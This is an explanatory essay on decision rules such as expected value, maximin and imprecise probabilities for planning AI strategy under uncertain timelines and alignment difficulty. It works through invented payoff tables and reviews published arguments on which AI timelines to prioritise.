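# Decision rules for AI strategy under deep uncertainty: expected value, maximin, minimax regret, robust satisficing and info-gap

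## The problem: choosing an AI strategy without agreed probabilities

Governments, foundations, AI companies and research groups have to plan for advanced AI before anyone knows how it will turn out. Almost every plan depends on two unknowns. One is timelines, meaning how long it will be until AI changes the world roughly as much as an industrial revolution. The other is the difficulty of alignment, meaning how hard it is to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. A strategy that suits one combination of answers can be nearly useless under another. For example, training a new generation of researchers does little good if the critical decisions are made in the next two years, while a crash programme on today's systems may have little lasting value if those decisions are twenty years away.

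A decision rule is a method for choosing between options under uncertainty. The most familiar one, maximising expected value, picks the option with the highest average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Economists, statisticians and engineers devised others (maximin, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret, robust satisficing, info-gap) largely for use when they distrusted the probabilities or had none. Most arguments about AI strategy concern the facts, but two people who agreed on every fact could still back different strategies if they used different rules.

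### Options, scenarios and payoffs

Decision theorists lay such a problem out as a grid. Each row is an option available to the planner. Each column is a scenario (or state), one way the world might turn out, described in enough detail to determine how well each option does. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good that option's result is in that scenario. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in scenario s. The planner would like to pick the option with the highest w(c, s*), where s* is the scenario that will actually occur, but cannot do so because s* is unknown.

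Drawing up the grid of options and contingencies is a large part of choosing a strategy. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that formal decision rules start from a finished grid, which means someone has already thought of every option worth considering, identified every contingency that matters, and divided the possibilities finely enough to see what each option leads to. Nobody has done this to general satisfaction for AI, and a good decision rule cannot make up for a badly drawn grid.

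Helgeson also mentions the standard requirement that the scenarios should not depend, causally or probabilistically, on which option the planner takes. An effort to slow AI development seems to violate this, because it aims to change when transformative AI arrives and so seems to move the planner from one column to another. The planner can avoid this problem by defining the columns by what would happen without any such effort. "Early" then means that transformative AI would come early if nobody acted to delay it, and any delay a slowdown achieves counts towards its payoff in that column. Similarly, "hard" describes the alignment problem itself, not how much progress anyone has made on it.

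### An invented example

The example used from here on has four options. The near-term push puts all available effort into testing present systems, fixing their faults, and improving the safeguards of the companies building them. The long-run build puts it into field-building and institutions, such as training researchers and setting up regulators, which take years to mature. The split does some of both, with diminishing returns to each. The slowdown puts it into slowing AI development through law or international agreement, to gain time.

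The four scenarios combine early or late arrival of transformative AI with tractable or hard alignment. The exact cutoff between early and late does not matter, as long as every possible arrival date falls on one side of it. AI that never becomes transformative would have to count as very late, which is one of several ways in which four scenarios are too few. All the payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

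| Option (invented payoffs) | Early and tractable | Early and hard | Late and tractable | Late and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term push | 90 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Long-run build | 50 | 5 | 90 | 60 |
| Split | 75 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| Slowdown | 55 | 30 | 50 | 45 |

These scores rest on a few assumptions. Work on present systems is most valuable when those systems, or their close successors, are the ones that matter, so the near-term push scores 90 if AI comes early and alignment is tractable, but only 10 if AI comes late and alignment is hard. The long-run build needs time to set up its institutions. If alignment is hard, it scores 5 when AI comes early, because those institutions are only half-finished when they are needed, and 60 when AI comes late. The slowdown's scores vary least, from 30 to 55. Extra time is useful when alignment is hard, but when it is tractable, most of the effort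 would have done more good elsewhere.

The split's payoffs reflect diminishing returns, because the first half of the money spent on either kind of work buys more than the second half would. The split earns 75, 15, 80 and 40. With constant returns, it would earn the midpoints between the near-term push and the long-run build, which are somewhat lower at 70, 12.5, 75 and 35.

### Dominance, and why it does not settle the matter

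Option d dominates option c if its payoff is at least as high in every scenario and higher in at least one, that is, if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every s, with strict inequality for some s. An option that earned the midpoint payoffs just mentioned would do worse than the split in every scenario, so a planner could reject it without probabilities or any further decision rule. Dominitz and Manski report a near-consensus among researchers that a planner should drop dominated options, provided that finding them uses no resources.

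In the example there is nothing to strike off. The near-term push has the highest payoff of all when AI comes early and alignment is tractable, so no other row can dominate it. The long-run build is highest in both late scenarios, and the slowdown is highest when AI comes early and alignment is hard. The split is never highest, so it takes a comparison with each rival in turn:

- It beats the near-term push in both late scenarios (80 against 60, and 40 against 10).
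- It beats the long-run build in both early ones (75 against 50, and 15 against 5).
- It beats the slowdown in both tractable ones (75 against 55, and 80 against 50).

None of the four options is dominated, since each does better than any given rival in at least one scenario and worse in another. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, in a 1967 textbook that Dominitz and Manski quote, called situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting". Dominitz and Manski themselves think that once the dominated options are eliminated, there may be reasonable ways to choose among the rest, but no uniquely optimal one.

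The result depends heavily on which scenarios the table includes. A planner who is certain that transformative AI will come late can delete the two early scenarios. The long-run build then has the highest payoff in both remaining scenarios, so it dominates every other option. If the planner is certain that AI will come early, the near-term push dominates the long-run build and the split, which leaves only the near-term push and the slowdown. If the planner is certain that alignment is hard, the slowdown dominates the near-term push and the split, which leaves the slowdown and the long-run build. Certainty that alignment is tractable rules out only the slowdown.

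Dominitz and Manski warn that a list of scenarios narrower than the evidence warrants makes some options look dominated when they are not. They call the unfounded confidence behind such a list "incredible certitude". They think it is just as real a fault to make the list so wide that it ignores credible information, which they call nihilism. Some disagreements over AI strategy probably arise because people have ruled out scenarios without noticing, and no decision rule can help with those. The harder cases are those in which everyone accepts that all four scenarios are possible and still has to choose.

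### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A planner's options at that point depend on how much is known about the chances of each scenario. The usual starting point is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it knows from records of thousands of houses roughly what share will burn, and it can pool the policies so that the premiums on most houses cover the losses on a few. Knight argued that when a situation is "in a high degree unique", there is no group of similar cases to count or pool, and people act on opinion.

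Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is less clean than it is usually taken to be. He added that a person facing a single case still expresses their opinion as a number, as so many successes in so many trials, and feels towards it as towards any other probability. He thought that whether the uncertainty was measurable made no practical difference to conduct in that one case. A defender of expected value could accept most of this.

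Most later writers use the classification of decisions that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave in a 1957 textbook on game theory. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe it in *Tough enough?*, a decision is under certainty when each action leads to one known outcome, under risk when each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

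That last category is broad, and Walker, Harremoës, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) divided it further in *Defining uncertainty*, mainly for people who build models to advise policymakers. Their scale starts with determinism, the unattainable state of knowing everything precisely. Statistical uncertainty comes next and roughly matches Luce and Raiffa's risk. Under scenario uncertainty, a planner can describe a range of outcomes but does not understand the mechanisms well enough to give any of them a probability. Under recognised ignorance, even the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. The scale ends with total ignorance, in which people do not know that they do not know.

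"Deep uncertainty" refers to the lower part of this scale, though its users draw the boundary in different places. A 2013 encyclopedia definition quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad covers situations in which people can list plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood, and worse ones in which they know only that they do not know. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American policy research organisation that did much to develop the field, defines the term more broadly. It calls uncertainty deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Including disagreement matters for policy because a government whose ten advisers each hold a confident forecast still faces deep uncertainty if the forecasts conflict and it has no good ground for preferring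 one.

For a table of options and scenarios, deep uncertainty is usefully defined as a situation in which people can list the scenarios but have no agreed or well-supported probabilities for them. Dominitz and Manski use the term in almost this way, as a synonym for what economists call ambiguity. This definition excludes total ignorance, because a scenario that nobody has thought of cannot have a column in the table.

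### Why AI is a plausible case

AI timelines and alignment difficulty fit that description rather well. The arrival of transformative AI would be a one-off event, so we have no past arrivals from which to estimate a frequency. There is plenty of data on trends in computing power, investment and test scores, but predicting a date from these trends requires a model of which capabilities are enough to transform an economy and what might delay them, and experts do not agree on one.

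Confident predictions of AI timelines also have a discouraging record. Dominitz and Manski begin their paper by recalling one from 1960, when Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won both the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". One failed forecast is weak evidence about today's forecasts, which can draw on far more capable systems, but it shows that even an eminent researcher can be wrong by decades.

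Alignment difficulty may be the worse of the two cases. Nobody has yet had to align a system far more capable than its overseers in all areas, and results from weaker systems bear on that problem only if the stronger ones resemble them in the relevant ways. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) names two habits that are common under such conditions. "Wishful extrapolation" is the use of untenable assumptions to extend findings beyond the cases that support them, and "dueling certitudes" are contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. An adviser who is sure that present methods will scale and another who is sure that they will fail can each argue coherently, and evidence from present systems may not be enough to show which is right.

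Probabilities for the four scenarios may still be useful despite this, and many forecasters would say they are. Whether they are trustworthy enough to act on is a separate dispute. Manski makes the more modest point that weak assumptions usually support a range, where strong ones yield a single figure, and that the range is easier for people to agree on.

### One forecast, a set of forecasts, or none

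A planner who accepts precise probabilities assigns each scenario a single probability, and these add up to 1. Here are two such forecasts for the example table, both invented, like the payoffs.

| Forecast (invented) | Early and tractable | Early and hard | Late and tractable | Late and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-leaning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Long-leaning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

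The two forecasts differ mainly about timelines. The columns add up to a 70% chance of early arrival in the short-leaning forecast and 30% in the long-leaning one. The chances that alignment is tractable are close, at 70% and 60%.

If the evidence does not single out either forecast, the planner can keep both by using imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one complete, precise forecast and the whole committee represents the state of opinion. Part of the motivation is to avoid false precision. In the entry's example, if someone's probability for a large rise in global temperature is 0.75, why not 0.75001? With such a set, an option has a separate expected value for each member, and members may rank the options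 differently.

If the committee for the example table consists of the two forecasts and every blend of them, the chance of early arrival ranges from 30% to 70%, and the chance that AI comes early and alignment is hard ranges from 10% to 20%. These ranges are useful summaries, but they lose information. For example, no blend of the two forecasts produces the assignment 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, even though each probability falls within the range for its scenario.

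Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the standard argument that a set of probability assignments can represent something no single forecast can. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they maximise expected value, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single probability assignment fits both. A set of assignments can allow for both preferences, because it gives red a chance of exactly one third and blue anything from zero to two thirds, and people may reasonably dislike a bet whose odds they cannot pin down. Not everyone accepts that reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pattern was rarer in some experiments than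 its fame suggests, and that a rival explanation is that people merely suspect, often with good reason, that whoever offers the bet knows something they do not.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for imprecise probabilities to Walker and colleagues' scale, between statistical uncertainty and scenario uncertainty. It would cover cases in which the evidence supports a set of probability assignments but no single one. How wide the set should be is a further judgement. A narrow set comes close to ordinary risk, and one that includes every possible assignment rules nothing out.

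Last, a planner may assign no probabilities and treat the four scenarios only as possible. This differs from calling them equally likely, because a probability of 0.25 for each is a precise forecast that needs evidence as much as the short-leaning one does. Without probabilities, the planner can use only the sixteen payoffs.

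## Maximise expected value, weighting each future by probability and leverage

A planner who is willing to give every scenario a probability, p(s), can rank the options by expected value:

EV(c) = Σ p(s) × w(c, s)

Under the short-leaning forecast, the near-term push has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 62. The other expected values are calculated the same way.

| Option | Expected value, short-leaning forecast | Expected value, long-leaning forecast |
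|---|---|---|
| Near-term push | 62 | 47 |
| Long-run build | 50 | 64.5 |
| Split | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Slowdown | 48 | 47.5 |

The near-term push is the best option under the first forecast and the worst under the second, where the long-run build is best. The split comes second with the same score under both forecasts, but that consistency does not count in its favour under the rule. A planner who could not decide between the forecasts would have to combine them into one to get an answer from the rule.

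Regret is the gap, in a given scenario, between an option's payoff and the best payoff on the list. Some planners care more about this gap than about the average result, but minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value. The best payoffs in the four columns are 90, 30, 90 and 60, which average 75 under both forecasts, so an option's expected regret is 75 minus its expected value. Under the short-leaning forecast, expected regret is 13 for the push, 14.5 for the split, 25 for the build and 27 for the slowdown. Under the long-leaning forecast, it is 10.5 for the build, 14.5 for the split, 27.5 for the slowdown and 28 for the push. The two rules agree for any table and any forecast because the average of the best payoffs does not depend on which option the planner picks, so regret changes the ranking only if the planner does something other than average it.

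### Savage's theorem

The usual argument for averaging is that someone who takes thousands of similar bets will end up with roughly the average result. That argument is much weaker for a one-off event like the arrival of transformative AI.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave an argument for maximising expected value that does not depend on the decision being repeated. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain how it combined two earlier results. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had shown how to infer a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept, assuming the value of money was known. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to infer the value a person puts on outcomes, assuming the probabilities were known. Savage derived both from only a person's ranking of the available acts.

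Using the same kind of grid, he laid down seven axioms for the ranking. The first is that it must be complete (the person can compare any two acts) and transitive (if they rank a above b and b above c, they rank a above c). The second, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that states in which two acts lead to the same result should not affect the choice between them. The third is that a good consequence is good whichever state produces it, and the fourth is that the event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The other three are more technical and mostly ensure that the ranking is rich enough to yield exact numbers.

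Savage's representation theorem shows that anyone who satisfies all seven of his axioms acts exactly as if they assigned a single probability to each event and a single utility (a number for how much they value it) to each consequence, and always preferred the option with the higher expected utility. If the theorem is a good guide to rational choice, Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is no longer important for decisions. As Pawitan and Lee stress, Savage's probabilities apply to a single election as readily as to a coin toss. Planners who say they have no probability for early AI would still be acting on one if their choices obeyed the axioms.

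The argument relies mainly on the sure-thing principle, which also draws most of the objections. Savage illustrated it with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Pawitan and Lee object that this example shows dominance, which hardly anyone disputes. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) likewise note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the principle only as an informal idea of dominance, to motivate his second and third axioms.

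The second axiom is more demanding. Suppose three horses, A, B and C, are in a race, and someone prefers a ticket that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins. Now let both tickets also pay $100 if C wins. The axiom requires the person to still prefer the first ticket, because both tickets pay the same if C wins and so the change gives no reason to switch.

Ellsberg's urn directly challenges this. A bet on "not blue" is a bet on red with a prize for yellow added, and a bet on "not red" is a bet on blue with the same prize added. People who prefer red to blue but "not red" to "not blue" therefore break the axiom. Their reason is that adding yellow to blue turns an unknown chance into a known chance of two thirds, so the dispute is about whether knowing the odds has value in itself. Savage thought such preferences were errors to correct. When his own first answers to a similar puzzle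 by the economist Maurice Allais conflicted with his axioms, he changed his answers.

The reference article *Decision Theory* sets out this style of argument in three steps: impose axioms on a person's preferences, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that anyone who obeys them maximises expected utility. The third step is a mathematical proof, so the second is the one to dispute. The theorem also has limits that its defenders accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities it derives need not be the person's actual beliefs, although they usually offer the best explanation of the person's preferences. The theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities a person should have. A planner who was 99% sure of late arrival for no good reason could satisfy all seven axioms.

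### Inconsistent choices

Defenders of expected value also argue that people who break the axioms end up undermining their own plans. Suppose the Ellsberg chooser will learn whether the marble is yellow before committing to a bet. In one game yellow pays nothing, and in the other it pays the full prize. If the marble is not yellow, both games offer the same choice between betting on red and betting on blue. Beforehand, the chooser prefers to plan on red in the first game and blue in the second. But once they know the marble is not yellow, what yellow would have paid seems irrelevant, so they will presumably choose the same colour in both games and abandon one of their plans. They might even pay in advance to have someone hold them to that plan.

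A person can resist this by carrying out the plan they made, on the grounds that they were choosing a whole plan from the start. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a related theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which rational people may give extra weight to worse outcomes and so break the sure-thing principle. Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have argued that only people who maximise ordinary expected utility are rational. Buchak replies that their arguments fail, though she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

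Rules that ignore probabilities have a similar problem. Pawitan and Lee connect the sure-thing principle to John Milnor's condition that adding the same amount to every payoff in one column of a payoff table should not change the ranking of the options. Expected value always meets this condition, since every option's average rises equally. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case can violate it. In the example table, that rule picks the slowdown, whose worst payoff is 30. Suppose a discovery elsewhere adds 50 to every option's payoff when AI comes early and alignment is hard. The rule now picks the long-run build, whose worst payoff has become 50, over the slowdown, whose worst is 45, even though the discovery helped every option equally. A defender of the rule can say that this is sensible, because the discovery removed the danger the slowdown guarded against. Someone who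 accepts Savage's axioms will reply that the danger should have counted only in proportion to its probability from the start.

Other critics instead give up completeness and use a range of probabilities. Elga argues against this in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, though he concedes that it is tempting when the evidence is thin and odd.

A planner who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate can miss a certain gain. Suppose the planner puts the chance of early AI arrival anywhere from 30% to 70%, as the committee in the previous section did. One project gains 15 if AI comes early and loses 10 if it comes late, and another does the reverse. Across the range, each project's expected value runs from −2.5 to 7.5. A planner who accepts only projects with a positive expected value throughout the range will reject both, although together they guarantee a gain of 5. A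 planner who considers both proposals at once can see this and accept the pair, but proposals often arrive one at a time.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects probability intervals for a more practical reason. He thinks any interval wide enough to hold all the plausible beliefs would run nearly from 0 to 1, so someone who acted only when every probability in the interval favoured the action would never do anything. This is probably too strong, since a planner can defend a narrower range, and some rules for using a range don't require such agreement. He argues more persuasively that a planner who maximises expected value can still be cautious, by allowing for errors in their models and scrutinising actions whose possible harm is large compared with their benefit. He also grants that people can avoid being exploited by a bookmaker without maximising expected value, but he thinks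 avoiding exploitation is too low a standard for a decision rule.

### "Do your best with probabilities and values"

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known practical statement of this position in *Climate Matters* (2012). He accepted that the climate evidence does not settle all the relevant probabilities. His advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad quote it, was to stick with expected value because it is well founded, and to "do your best with probabilities and values". For AI, that means writing down a best guess for each scenario, however uncomfortable, and choosing the option with the highest expected value under those guesses.

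The main worry about this, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a policy that is best on one person's best guess might be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, on other probabilities that the evidence has not ruled out. In the example, a planner who settles on the short-leaning forecast chooses the near-term push, with an expected value of 62. If the long-leaning forecast was the better one, the push had an expected value of only 47, 17.5 less than the build. Someone who follows Broome can answer that if the long-leaning forecast deserved to be taken seriously, the best guess should already have moved towards it. That answer is fair when planners have some idea how much weight each forecast deserves, but weaker when they have none.

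Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, writes that the only sound justification he knows for the theory is to defend its axioms one at a time. He says this defence is "not incontrovertible" and that there are genuine reasons for doubt. He claims only that the theory is nearer to the truth than its rivals.

Broome favours an older version of the theory, in which people should maximise the expected goodness of the result. In the modern version, which is closer to what Savage's theorem supports, they maximise expected utility. Utility may rise more slowly than goodness, so a cautious person can prefer a safer option with a lower average without giving up expected utility. The choice between versions can change the result when the options are close. If a planner takes the square root of each payoff in the example before averaging, which shrinks the advantage of very high payoffs, the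 split beats the push by 7.53 to 7.50 on the short-leaning forecast. The build stays ahead on the long-leaning forecast.

### Why the likeliest future does not decide

Maximising expected value means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, though people sometimes take it to mean planning for the most likely outcome. Broome points out that a house fire is unlikely but would be bad enough to justify buying an extinguisher. He complained that climate scientists concentrated on the most likely warming when less likely, more extreme warming might matter more. More than half of the published estimates he looked at gave a greater than 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by over 6.7°C.

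He also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that an unlikely disaster automatically outweighs everything else. A 1% chance of billions of deaths comes to tens of millions of expected deaths, which is about what he thought the likely course of climate change would cause. Whether the disaster dominates depends on how bad it would be beyond the deaths, for example on whether it matters that future generations would never exist. The planner therefore has to calculate the expected harm, which requires a moral judgement as well as a probability.

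In the AI example, when the four scenarios have the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 from the previous section, the split has a higher expected value than the near-term push, 63 against 61. The push is the best option in by far the most likely scenario, early arrival with tractable alignment, where it beats the split by 15 points, but the split does much better in the two late scenarios. These probabilities differ from the short-leaning forecast only in moving 10 percentage points from "early and hard" to "late and hard", and moving 5 would have been enough to put the split ahead. When results are this close, planners should be wary of treating the winner as clearly best.

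The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about dates in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A plan built around the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of targeting the wrong one.

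Planners therefore need to know how likely each future is and how much leverage they have in it, meaning how much good an effort would do if that future came about. A future with a 10% chance deserves as much effort as one with a 40% chance if the same effort would do four times as much good there. The payoffs in the example table already include leverage, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. People without such a table tend to estimate probability and leverage separately.

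In the table, the choice of option matters most when AI is late and alignment is hard, where the best and worst options differ by 50 points. The gap is 40 points in each tractable scenario and 25 when AI is early and alignment is hard. Weighted by the short-leaning forecast, the gaps become 20 for early and tractable, 8 for late and tractable, and 5 for each of the hard scenarios. Real leverage might follow a completely different pattern, and most of the recent argument about AI timelines is about what that pattern is.

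### Forethought's estimates

Many people in AI safety assume that short timelines have the highest leverage, because few people are working on the problem now and because the risk is greater if AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions this. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

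- **End of 2027.** A leading US company very likely gets there first. Progress is then rapid and mostly driven by software, so one company or government could gain overwhelming power. The world looks much as it did when they wrote, with no binding international agreements. AI safety funders are rich but have no time to spend most of the money well.
- **End of 2035.** The US probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
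- **End of 2045.** China and the US are about equally likely to lead. AI safety researchers have had twenty years to learn and build up resources, though the field may be crowded, or the important work may be happening in China. Progress is slower still, so people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour along the way.

The note sets aside how likely these dates are and asks only about leverage, which it divides in two. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI and K the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale from 0 (a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is P × K. If an effort raises these to P′ and K′, the gain splits exactly:

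P′K′ − PK = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first term is takeover impact, the reduction in takeover risk times the value of the future it saves. The second is trajectory impact, the improvement in the future without a takeover times the chance of no takeover. Preventing a coup by people who control advanced AI would be an example of the second. With invented figures, if the chance of no takeover (P) rises from 0.80 to 0.81 and the value of the future without one (K) rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the takeover impact is 0.002 and the trajectory impact is 0.0081. The takeover impact is smaller because the future being saved is expected to be mediocre.

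People working on takeover risk should therefore care about K, which earlier arguments about leverage mostly left out. MacAskill and Taylor estimated K for each date by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on the earlier steps going well.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
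| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (as published) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

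Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future will be, but both think it will be best if AI research is automated in 2035. Taylor's figure for 2035 is 1.29 times her figure for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his, hence the note's summary that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. Given these ratios, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

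The comparison then has to account for probability. If a planner thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 and uses the higher ratio, 2027 is the better target only if the effort would cut the risk by about three times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one.

Forethought says that the main thing lowering the value of the future on short timelines is the danger of extreme power concentration, which it defines as fewer than twenty people controlling nearly all the world's resources. But the table's row for this danger favours 2035 over 2027 by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. Most of the difference comes from the two rows below it, on values and reflection. Milder concentration of power feeds into the row on values, but Taylor calls her figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the last one. Taylor's column for 2045 also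 seems to contain an error. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from the published 93% to about 75%. This error does not affect the comparison between 2035 and 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor say they first expected the future to be better on longer timelines, but changed their minds largely because China would then be more likely to lead. They add that short timelines could have ranked first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They want readers to take away the idea that K belongs in the calculation, which seems right even if the figures change.

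The resulting advice depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once pass the break-even point and should concentrate on short timelines, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should aim nearer to 2035, because a new organisation can't usefully absorb billions in a year or two, and later there may be a period when money can buy large amounts of research from AI systems that people still control. The note also puts past growth of the effective altruism movement, a community closely involved in AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other funders will probably have taken up the problem by then, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

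The note tentatively favours 2045 for trajectory impact, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines, with more time for research and slower progress at the end. That makes improvements to the future more likely to count. The note expresses more uncertainty about whether people could improve the future more on longer timelines, because the AI safety community has unusually close ties to today's leading companies and would probably lose influence if governments took over.

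The note never estimates how much more risk researchers could remove on short timelines, which is the weak point in its advice to them. It gives the threshold and says it is plausible that some people pass it.

### The case for acting on short timelines

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines because of both their probability and their leverage. He puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years at about 25%, and within five years at about 50%. He argues that work on short timelines has more leverage because they are more neglected, it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed less, and there is more risk to reduce. He also expects work done for short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes later, and thinks work done for long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

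Only the last of these arguments would change the table. The payoff of 10 for the near-term push when AI is late and alignment is hard assumes that very little of that work would carry over. Forethought partly agrees with him, because research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems later. But it adds that some long-run work suffers if it is delayed. For example, a programme to train researchers that starts in 2031 will not have produced anyone with ten years' experience by 2035.

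A post on the blog Multiplier applies Greenblatt's view to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective, but only from 2029 through 2036. The post uses rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed for when the important decisions about AI will fall: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. On those figures the degree is just worth taking, because the student misses the first 15% but gains 40% on the next 45%, which is worth 18 percentage points.

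Then the post adds leverage, counting work before 2029 at three times the normal rate and work after 2036 at a third of it. The weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44 points to gain about 17, and so should go straight to work. The author adapted the multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be "totally wrong". But the conclusion holds as long as the multiplier for work before 2029 is above 1.2, the point at which the degree breaks even. A better defence of the degree would dispute the dates, or the assumption that a person without it could do equally useful work straight away.

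In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests that people focus on roughly the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that the relevant AI will have arrived. His reasons for favouring shorter timelines are neglectedness, predictability, and the fact that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse. In favour of longer timelines, he notes that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later, and that some projects need many steps in sequence.

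Two of his arguments support opposite priorities, depending on how dangerous AI is. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent it should focus on those. If disaster is very likely, humanity may have a real chance mostly in long timelines, so effort should go there. Effort does the most good where the outcome could still go either way. Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore holds only up to a point, and that point depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows.

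Delaney acknowledges that planning for a percentile is a shortcut, and that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines. The date they plan for also depends on whose forecast they use. The 30th percentile is about three years away on Greenblatt's forecast and between five and twelve years away on Ord's.

### Broad timelines and a shared portfolio

Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold broad timelines and plan for the whole range, instead of arguing over whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and most give a very wide distribution when asked for a full one. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at almost every mental task, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100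 years away.

He therefore recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more. He suspects that the AI safety community has gone too far and may now be betting on early arrival.

He uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had if there were no hurry. He had once put off writing another book for fear of being too late, and now thinks he overestimated that risk.

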